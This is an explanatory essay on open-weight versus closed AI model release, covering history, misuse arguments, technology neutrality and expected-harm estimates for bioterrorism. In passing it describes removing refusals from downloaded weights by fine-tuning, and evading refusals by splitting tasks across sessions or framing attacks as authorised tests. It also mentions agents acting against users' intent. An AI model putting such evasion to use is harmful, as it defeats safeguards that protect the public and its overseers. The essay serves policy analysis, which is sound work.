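# Open and closed release of AI models, and whether "bad actors with AI" describes the risk

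## What is an open-weight model, and what is the dispute about?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a computer adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the training data well. The trained model then computes every answer from its weights and the user's input. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that the US company OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service, such as a chat website.

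Developers and governments disagree about whether publishing the weights of powerful models is safe. Supporters say publication helps research, privacy and countries with little computing power of their own. Critics answer that criminals can download the weights too, and that nobody can recall them once they are published. This dispute rests on a more basic disagreement about where harm comes from. If malicious people cause it, perhaps the police, banks and laboratories should deal with it, whichever models are available. But if a capable model changes what those people can do, releasing it is itself a safety decision. Researchers also worry about some harms that involve no malicious person.

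### What a download allows

Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, or on a rented one, without the developer's permission or knowledge. If they use their own computer, they can process sensitive data without sending it to anyone else. They can study the model's internals and test it for flaws in ways that a closed service does not allow. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does, and share the result with others.

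The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives benign examples of fine-tuning, such as adapting a model to a minority language with few resources, to legal drafting or to medical note-taking. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and fine-tuning one costs far less, so publishing a model's weights lets people build on models they could not afford to train.

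People can also use the same technique to remove safeguards, which are developers' measures against harmful use. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with more training. Filters on requests are separate code, which a user can delete. Monitoring and account bans exist only on the developer's service, so they do not apply to downloaded copies.

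Users quickly make many variants of open-weight models. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face, a leading model-sharing website, counted 151,448 models derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. Users were adding roughly 180 to 210 more a day.

Someone who is allowed to download an open-weight model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives hardware prices for two of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025. Llama 3.1 405B, from the US company Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, even with the model's numbers rounded to save memory. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs eight of a larger chip, for about $256,000. But people can rent chips instead of buying them, and a small model that DeepSeek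 trained to imitate its larger R1 runs on a personal computer. The expense keeps most hobbyists from owning a machine that can run the largest models, but it is a much weaker barrier to a company, a state or an organised criminal group.

### What the developer gives up

While the weights stay private, every request passes through computers that the developer controls or can supervise. Solaiman and colleagues describe how the operator can check who a user is, limit the number of requests, watch for abuse and block an account. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that the developer can update its filters or shut the system down. The developer can't do any of this to a copy on somebody else's machine.

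Later fixes are also less effective for open-weight models. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that products built on the flawed version inherit the flaw.

Recall fails for a similar reason. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can upload it again. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them. A week after the announcement, an unauthorised copy was circulating as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another. Hugging Face took down copies at Meta's request within days. Two weeks later Meta was still filing takedown notices, by then against a script that fetched the weights from a mirror site.

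A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw a published one. This is the simplest argument for caution, and it means that much depends on the tests done before release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe.

The argument for closed release does not settle the dispute. Delaying release keeps the model from people who would have used it well. The monitoring that catches abuse also lets a company see its customers' requests. A closed developer keeps its means of control but may not use them well, and people still misuse closed services. Solaiman and colleagues cite cases in which people consulted popular chat interfaces in connection with terrorist attacks, and they note that an easy interface makes a model accessible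 to malicious people with little computer skill.

### The range between private and public

"Open" and "closed" are shorthand for a range of arrangements. The table below shows roughly how Bengio and colleagues describe them. An API is a channel that other people's software uses to send requests to a model.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model for its own use | Google's Flamingo |
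| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, within the developer's service | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer trained the model, under a restrictive licence | BigScience's BLOOM |
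| Fully open | All of this without limits on use | The Swiss model Apertus |

Zhang draws the critical line where the weights become downloadable. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API gives up much of its control, but it can still withdraw access.

Journalists and companies often call every downloadable model "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that imposes few conditions. Meta published Llama without its training code and under a licence that forbids some uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, also asks for an account of the training data. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account it asks for. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* makes the general point that public availability does not necessarily amount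 to meaningful openness.

The distinction matters little for misuse, since a fraudster needs only the weights, but it matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know why a model learned a particular bias or whether its training data included the answers to a test.

### A short history of open releases

AI researchers used to share trained models routinely. OpenAI broke with this practice on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs of text. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and it released a much smaller one instead. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called the decision unusual and said academics in the field had reacted largely negatively. Some saw nothing special in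 the model, and some suspected that OpenAI wanted media attention. The digital-rights group EFF summarised OpenAI's worry as "bad actors" running disinformation campaigns, an early use of that phrase in the debate.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, by size: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that the gaps left time to analyse risks and benefits before the next step. Outside partners studied the model in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more inclined to finish the release. Specialists on extremism at the Middlebury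 Institute showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four ideologies after they fine-tuned it on them. Yet in November OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Conor Leahy announced that he would publish his own replica in defiance of OpenAI. One public replication cost about $50,000 in computing.

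Both sides can cite this episode. OpenAI found no serious harm from GPT-2, and withholding it delayed access to such a model by a few months. But GPT-2 was weak by later standards, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about stronger models, and it was cheap to copy. A lone researcher cannot reproduce a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Withholding such a model works until rival developers catch up, provided that nobody steals the weights.

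OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and its later flagship models private, and it did not publish another open-weight language model until August 2025. Meta, by contrast, released Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, after the first Llama had leaked, and allowed many commercial uses. By July 2024 it had also published the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which was competitive with closed models.

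DeepSeek then published R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence with very few conditions. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it performed comparably to o1, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI, on a number of benchmarks. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads, derived models, market share and performance, and found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Eight of the ten most used models that month on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Mozilla counted seven of those eight as Chinese-built.

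By then the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The US government had debated a ban and decided against it. Companies outside the United States now make many of the decisions about what to publish.

### Where people disagree

"Risk from AI" can mean misuse, misalignment or structural risk. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help, such as a fraud or a cyberattack. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. At the extreme, it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many parties, with no single party at fault, as when competing companies each cut their testing short because the others do. Bengio and colleagues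 divide the risks in nearly the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Most of the argument over open weights is about misuse. One camp holds that people cause the harm, so society should act on people and uses. Fraud is already a crime. Whichever model an attacker has, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and businesses can require a second proof of identity at login. This camp argues that restricting release burdens honest users while determined criminals find other tools. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in November 2019, when it acknowledged that motivated actors can replicate language models without any release.

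Their opponents hold that release matters because capable models change what people can do. More people may become able to cause a disaster even if the number who want to stays the same. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the other means available. They use "marginal risk" for the risk that a release as a whole adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

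Bengio and colleagues point out that small marginal risks can add up to a large increase in risk. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every release in a long series can pass a marginal-risk test while the series as a whole leaves the world much more dangerous than before. The assessment also has to include defenders, who can download the same models. A technology's offence-defence balance describes whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

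Someone can hold parts of both views. Zhang accepts that developers should test what their models can do, but argues that the results are hard to interpret until the tester specifies the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The same model might be useless to a lone novice and redundant for a state laboratory, but enable a competent small group to carry out an attack it otherwise could not.

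A further objection to the whole debate is that talk of "bad actors" implies that the main danger of AI is malicious people obtaining it. Anyone who looks only for such people will miss misalignment and structural risk, which can cause harm that nobody intends. Bengio and colleagues observe that risks come from a model's interactions with individuals, institutions and other technologies as well as from the model in isolation. Even if every user is honest, a hidden flaw in published weights passes to everyone who builds on them, and the developer cannot recall the weights. But publication also lets many more researchers look for the flaw, so the objection does not settle whether to publish.

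## Is misuse caused by people rather than by models?

When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a fake email from a bank, the fraudster commits the crime, not the chatbot. Hardly anyone in the dispute over open weights denies this, but they disagree about what follows from it. People who say that misuse comes from people rather than models may be making any of four arguments. The first is that tools are morally neutral and only users do wrong. The second is that a model lacks the context that makes a request harmful, so nobody can train it to refuse only harmful requests. The third is that the law should govern uses and leave general-purpose technology alone. The fourth is an estimate that very few people want to cause mass harm, so few would use a dangerous tool to do it. These arguments need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the rest.

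### Neutral tools, lawful uses and scarce intent

The argument that technology is neutral is much older than AI. The philosopher of technology Joseph Pitt gave it an unusually full defence in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). He argued that values belong to people and not to the things they make, and that someone who uses a machine to do something has chosen to do it and cannot blame the machine. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who extends the claim to software. She argues that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself, and gives the example of GPS, which began as a military technology and now helps to deliver pizzas.

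In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a published model will do no harm, because a model is a general-purpose computing device. Similarly, no manufacturer can build a computer that is incapable of emailing a blackmail threat. He argued that a company can offer a safer service only by giving customers limited access to the full model, which is far more powerful than the service.

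Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, made the legal argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed liability on the developers of very large AI models. His letter *Blenders Versus Bombs* distinguished a technology, which people can apply in many ways, from an application, which meets particular customers' needs. His example of a technology was an electric motor, which becomes an application when somebody puts it in a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb.

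Writing in TIME after the state assembly had passed SB 1047, Ng concluded that it "makes more sense to regulate a blender, rather than its motor". He argued that a motor maker cannot guarantee that no customer will build a bomb with its motor, so a law that makes it liable for the bomb requires the impossible. Ng expected compliance costs to discourage open models especially, which academics need for safety research. He wanted lawmakers to target harmful applications instead, and he praised a bill against non-consensual deepfake pornography that the US Senate had passed unanimously. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also criticized SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024) and wanted regulators to target applications rather than the underlying technology.

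The motor comparison works best where a legislature can define the wrongful use and a court can punish it afterwards, as with fake product reviews. It works less well for an attack that kills thousands of people, because punishment comes too late. Governments also restrict some general-purpose components. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their export controls, does not list blender motors, but it does list parts for certain high-speed electric motors because uranium centrifuges use them.

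So even with motors, the practical question is which ones to treat as special. SB 1047 singled out AI models trained with very large and costly amounts of computing power, and only their developers would have had duties under it, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. One can doubt that computing power identifies the dangerous models without believing that the law must ignore technology altogether. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he praised other bills that responded to current risks such as deepfakes and threats to online privacy.

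The claim that few people intend serious harm is more a forecast than a principle. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a general version of it in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), against the fear that technology will let lone individuals devastate the world. He argued that very few people want to kill strangers on a large scale, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to do it. If so, the number of attacks depends mainly on how many people want to attack, and better tools change it little.

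Few people want to commit mass killings, which is some comfort, but only as long as most of those people are incompetent. It is no comfort about fraud or sexual deepfakes, since plenty of people want to steal money or humiliate a former partner.

### Context that a model lacks

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that most questions about safety have no answer until somebody specifies the setting in which people will use the model. They find that people throughout the field assume a model is safe or unsafe in itself. Because of this assumption, companies test models for dangerous outputs before release, researchers try to make refusals more robust, and policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which the risk becomes serious. Narayanan and Kapoor think these efforts can help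 only to a limited extent.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models can use public information to write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person. But the email itself is ordinary text, which might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the attacker need not show to the model. A developer who wanted the model never to write a phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing. Stronger refusals do not help, because the attacker has not tricked the model into breaking its rules.

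They make the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They also argue that most of a would-be biological attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a developer who wanted to be certain of preventing misuse would have to make the model refuse all help with bioengineering.

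Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including AI-generated sexual images of children and verbatim copies of copyrighted text. The images are harmful however they are used, so it is important that models refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor also initially listed sexual images of adults who have not consented, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the person consented. But they added in a footnote that many developers refuse to generate any nudes, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

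The footnote is a significant concession, because a developer can deal with missing context by refusing a whole category of requests. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much honest users lose. Refusing to write any emails would be absurd, but many developers accept the loss when they refuse to generate nudes. Few people legitimately need detailed help with growing dangerous viruses, so refusing it might be acceptable too, even if the refusals stopped only some attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules out a perfect filter, but perfection is a high standard for a safeguard.

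Narayanan and Kapoor mainly advise defending the places where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message, and companies have been improving both for a couple of decades. Because someone can always misuse a model, Narayanan and Kapoor think tests before release should serve as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating a whole cyberattack from researching the victim to hiding the traces. They want outsiders to lead these tests because developers have a reason not to look for dangers. A developer that found one it could not train away would have to admit that it knew about the danger when it released the model.

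This advice suits phishing because the email has to pass through a defended server, but many other harms have no such checkpoint. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, agrees that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, partly because they can use open models that are already powerful enough for many purposes. He therefore also wants policymakers to concentrate on downstream effects. However, he reports that much malicious AI-generated content cannot be reliably detected, and that detection is imperfect even for sexual images of children.

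Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society. For example, people can no longer assume that a realistic video is authentic. They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear part of this burden, but they know of no legal tool that would force developers to do so.

The argument also creates a difficulty for supporters of open release, because the operator of a service can gather context that a single request lacks. It can review an account that has made hundreds of requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than training a model to judge each one. They call this a notable potential advantage of closed models, although in 2024 developers had published little evidence of how well it worked. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse,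 but an attacker who runs a downloaded copy privately would be responsible for monitoring and reporting himself.

### O'Keefe's reply

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about law and AI, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, calling some of their points important and others incorrect. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, while at other times the best intervention is on the system around the model or the setting in which people use it. Finding the right place takes skill, he wrote, and blanket statements that exclude either option are unhelpful.

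The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and aligning models is not useless, and O'Keefe accepts that some safety measures belong outside the model. Part of the dispute is about the word "property". Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can tell how safe a model is by examining the model alone, while O'Keefe says that changing a model can make people safer. Both claims can be true, just as good brakes prevent deaths even though they don't make a car safe with a drunk driver at the wheel. The two sides still disagree about how often changes to the model are worthwhile, which has to be settled separately for each harm.

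A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, pointed out that terrorists have misused planes and people have misused pharmaceuticals. Governments still regulate both so that they are safe in ordinary use, and perhaps even in mildly careless use. The commenter therefore thought that an exception for sexual images of children was not enough. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, car makers must allow for "ordinary abuse", including abuse that the law or a contract prohibits. These precedents mostly concern carelessness, though, and it is harder to design against a determined attacker.

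The Knight essay nonetheless finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, because harm usually comes from several parts of a system together. In its example, New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood-control system after a levee failed during Hurricane Katrina, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The example also supports O'Keefe's argument, since New Orleans still needs levees even though other failures contributed to the harm.

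*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, proposes that developers work around the missing context by setting hard limits on a model's capabilities instead of relying on it to judge requests. They could act on the training data, the weights, and the inputs and outputs during use. A model that never learned how to do something cannot explain it to anyone, whatever their purpose. But the paper accepts that each type of control fails in its own way when used alone, and that much knowledge has both good and bad uses. Removing such knowledge also takes it from honest users, so missing context still causes harm, but at an earlier stage.

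### Do guns kill people?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's safety depends on its setting. The neutrality thesis is the broader claim that no tool carries moral values of its own. Philosophers of technology have long debated it using the American gun lobby's slogan, "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Most now reject the thesis, and Pitt is the clearest exception.

Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument in two premises: if an artefact contains values in any interesting sense, someone must be able to identify them in it empirically, and nobody can. Pitt's test case is a story about Robert Moses, a New York planner who allegedly built low bridges over the Long Island parkways so that buses could not pass, which kept Black residents who relied on buses away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt argued that even if it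 is true, a drawing of such a bridge contains only bricks and measurements, and nothing in it marks the height as racist.

Boaz Miller replies that people can identify values by asking what a feature is for. In his account, an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. High bars that divide a city bench into seats, for instance, stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Miller adds that objects outlast their makers' attitudes. If Moses did build the bridges to enforce segregation, they kept buses out long after public opinion had turned against it.

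Sybren Heyndels also rejects neutrality, but thinks Miller's reply doesn't fully address the view it criticizes. Heyndels takes the neutrality thesis to be that artefacts can never embody moral values. One counterexample is enough to refute that, so critics can accept that many tools are neutral. Heyndels identifies counterexamples mainly by what the makers intended and what people mostly do with the artefact. By this test, the gas chambers of the Holocaust were evil and a sea dike is good.

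A general-purpose language model would probably count as neutral about fraud or murder, because its makers intend it for many other tasks and most people use it for those, but a version fine-tuned to write scams would not. The case against Pitt is convincing, but it gives little reason to think that publishing a general-purpose model is wrong.

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, Bruno Latour (1999) argues that a person and a gun change each other. Someone who only wanted to injure may want to kill once he is holding a gun. Person and gun then form a new agent with a new goal, and they share responsibility for the act. Latour disagrees with both the gun lobby, which treats the gun as a neutral carrier of its owner's will, and its opponents, who say that the gun turns a good citizen into a killer, because both assume that the person and the gun are already fixed before they come together.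 FutureLearn gives another of his examples, a speed bump, which changes a driver's aim from protecting other people to protecting the car's suspension.

It is hard to know how often tools change people's goals in this way. Miller, who raises this problem for a related theory, carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. The philosophers offer no way to predict which of the two men a person with a capable AI model would resemble.

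The philosopher David Morrow argues that a technology can make bad outcomes more likely even if people's feelings and aims do not change. As John Danaher explains it for the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, this can happen because a technology changes how easy different options are. By Latour's account, even the gun lobby has to admit that a gun adds something to a killing, because fists and knives are slower and messier. Morrow's version of the argument is the most useful one for the debate on AI because it replaces a question about the nature of tools with one that researchers can study.

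### Why blaming the user does not settle the matter

Even if Pitt is right that tools are neutral, a person can still do wrong by supplying one. If a shopkeeper sells a rifle to a man who has just said he will shoot his neighbour with it, the shopkeeper has done something terrible, even though the man alone pulls the trigger. Publishing a file is also something a person does, so the file's neutrality doesn't justify publishing it. A court decides who is guilty after a crime, but a developer has to decide beforehand whether to supply the tool, given what people will probably do with it.

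Miller considers this point through an extreme case, an engineer deciding whether to build a death camp. An engineer who believes technology is neutral can still refuse, because people will foreseeably use the camp for evil. Miller considers this a weaker reason than the camp itself being evil, since the engineer would have to weigh bad uses against possible good ones. That weighing sounds grotesque for a death camp, and Miller uses the case to show that the dispute over neutrality has practical consequences. But weighing good and bad uses seems right for a general-purpose model, which does have many good uses, and people who estimate marginal risk try to do the same.

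Each side of the philosophical debate accuses the other of helping people escape responsibility. Pitt worries that if machines contain values, people will blame the machines for their own actions. Miller replies that arms companies and dealers already use neutrality as an excuse, saying they only provide the tools. Heyndels holds that only humans can properly be blamed, but includes the makers. Designers of a new technology that many people will use have a duty to assess its possible harms, and can be at fault for not knowing about them. An attacker can be entirely guilty and the supplier also reckless, because blaming one doesn't reduce the blame the other deserves.

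The law sometimes assigns responsibility without regard to guilt. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "least cost avoider" principle, which places the burden of preventing a harm on whoever can do so at the lowest cost. For phishing, that may well be the email provider. For a rare and dangerous capability that only a few models have, it may be the developer, who can test for it before anyone else has the weights.

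Most countries let shops sell kitchen knives freely, restrict guns and forbid private stocks of nerve agents, even though a person does the killing in all three cases. The rules vary because the items differ in how much damage one user can do and in how valuable their legitimate uses are. The rules also affect people other than the buyer. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg remarks in *On Guns and other Devices* that a society in which guns circulate freely is a different place from one that strictly controls them. In a later post on his blog, *Jural Networks*, O'Keefe argued that wide access can increase risk even when a technology favours defenders overall. People who want to publish model weights therefore need an argument about damage and benefit, because pointing to the user's guilt is not enough. These comparisons don't show that model weights are more like nerve agents than like knives.

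### Systems that plan and act

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, whereas hammers, motors and rifles do nothing until someone operates them. In a typical agent, as Rescorla describes it, a program called a wrapper sends the user's request to the model with a list of tools, such as a calendar or a web browser. The model returns the name of a tool to use, and the wrapper runs it and sends the result back to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. If someone wants a meeting with Alice and Bob, the agent looks up when both are free and then sends the invitations. With other tools, the same loop can run any command on the user's computer.

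The comparison with tools still holds for guilt, since a person who sends an agent to break into a company's network is as guilty as one who does it by hand. But delegation weakens the argument that a model lacks the context to recognize misuse. A model that writes only the phishing email has no access to the malicious attachment, whereas an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has access to every step. This gives developers a better chance of training it to refuse.

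An attacker can try to get around a model's refusal by splitting the work between separate sessions, so that each contains only a harmless piece, or by presenting the attack as an authorised security test. Skilled attackers will often succeed, but unskilled attackers, who stand to gain the most from handing over the whole job, lose part of that gain if they have to divide it up themselves.

An agent also chooses how to carry out its task, and may do so in ways the user neither foresees nor wants. Rescorla reports that even a model's designers cannot reliably predict how it will behave on new inputs. He says current best practice is to assume that an agent will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* notes that lawyers often analyse agents in the terms they use for someone who acts on another's behalf.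 Making an agent reliably do what its user intends remains an unsolved technical problem.

Some people in AI safety share the view that a model is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, called the alignment of a model "mostly a type error", meaning that "alignment" does not properly apply to a model alone. But the commenter made an exception for models that develop objectives of their own, which a hammer cannot do.

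*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes, based on what AI agents can do, to impose legal duties directly on them and train them to obey a broad range of existing laws. It compares this with the invention of corporate personhood, which also gave duties to something that is not a human being. The proposal makes sense only for a system that can follow or break a rule, so it treats agents as more than neutral tools. It is also easier to carry out with closed models, because someone who downloads an agent's weights can try to train the obedience out of it, just as people remove refusals from chatbots.

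## If people do the harm, why does a model's capability matter?

Steven Pinker expects few mass attacks because few people want to commit one and few have the skill. A capable model might remove the shortage of skill, though someone would still have to decide to use it for harm. Whether scarce intent alone would keep attacks rare depends partly on how many people want to commit one.

### Four numbers multiplied together

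The harm from a given kind of misuse can be written as a product:

expected harm = people able to try × share of them willing × chance of success × harm per success

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as ten expected deaths. The terms in the formula are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the expected harm. If nobody is willing to do harm, the expected harm is zero whatever the technology. So under this formula, intent matters as much as people who blame the user say it does.

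But the other three terms matter just as much, and a model can raise each of them. It can teach people a task they could not do before, so more people are able to try. It can spot a mistake that would have ruined an attempt. And it can help a successful attacker reach more victims. A model seems least likely to change willingness.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out a mass attack in a given year if they could. If 10,000 people have the means, the expected number of attackers is one a century. If a new technology gives the means to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 100 a year, even though people are no more malicious than before.

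This jump happens only if the technology removes every obstacle. A model might explain an attack perfectly to 100 million people, but most of them still could not get the materials or do the laboratory work. In the table below, which continues the invented example, one attempt in ten succeeds and each success kills 1,000 people.

| Situation | People able to try | Attackers a year | Successes a year | Expected deaths a year |
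|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |
| The model removes every obstacle for 100 million people | 100,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Only 1 in 1,000 of them can get the materials | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Only 1 in 5 of those also has the laboratory skill | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2 |

In the last row, 10,000 times as many people have learned the theory from the model as knew it before, but expected deaths have only doubled. Two people can therefore accept the same formula and agree on how much information a model can provide, yet differ by a factor of thousands in their estimates of the danger because they disagree about the other obstacles an attacker faces.

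The remaining bottleneck is also a good place to intervene, which supports the view that society should guard materials and targets. But safety then depends entirely on that bottleneck. If a later model also teaches the laboratory skill, expected deaths rise from 2 to 10. If the materials also become easy to buy, expected deaths rise to 10,000.

Publishing a model's weights can increase the number of people able to do harm with it, because one skilled person can do the difficult part for everyone else. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and upload the result. For the largest models, however,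 Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

### Putting real estimates into the product

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, estimated a product of this kind for one narrow threat, a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He used six terms instead of four. He estimated how many people have the necessary education and money, what share of them could make a virus, and what share of those would get past practical obstacles such as the police. He then estimated how many would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

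His central estimate was that about 89,000 people could currently engineer and release such a virus. He estimated that this number would rise to 981,000 if AI systems became good enough to coach many more people through the laboratory work and help them plan the operation, and nobody took countermeasures. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed the model and gave lower median estimates for the AI scenario, 0.6% and 8,000 deaths a year.

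Righetti's estimate is very uncertain. His 90% range for the annual chance in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without AI. He estimates what would follow if AI crossed certain thresholds and leaves open whether any model has.

In this risk model, the number of able people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the newcomers are less dangerous on average. Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, and thirty times as likely as everybody else. The invented example applied one level of willingness to everyone, which overstates the danger if the people an AI model newly enables are mostly those who would never have tried.

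Righetti also assumes that people become more willing to try as models become more capable. In his AI scenario, the rate of attempts doubles among both science graduates and the general population. He argues that somebody who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of working is less likely to start than somebody who expects three months and a 20% chance. So the claim that a model leaves intent unchanged is only roughly true. If one reruns his central figures with willingness held at its starting level, the annual chance still rises to between 0.6% and 0.7%, so ability accounts for more than half of the increase.

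Willingness is also the hardest term to measure. From past attempts to get unconventional weapons, Righetti estimates about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents gives about 0.1 per million. Some of the experts he surveyed gave figures hundreds of times higher, but he suspects they misread the question. Public records undercount plots because police do not announce every one they stop. The records show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century (roughly 0.3 a year), but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use the poison.

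At a rate of 0.01 per million, the 100 million able people in the invented example would produce one attacker a year instead of 100. That would be a great relief if each attack killed ten people, but not if each killed a million.

The product can also suggest who the attacker is likely to be. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, with a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. If an attack occurs in this model, a powerful actor is probably behind it. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

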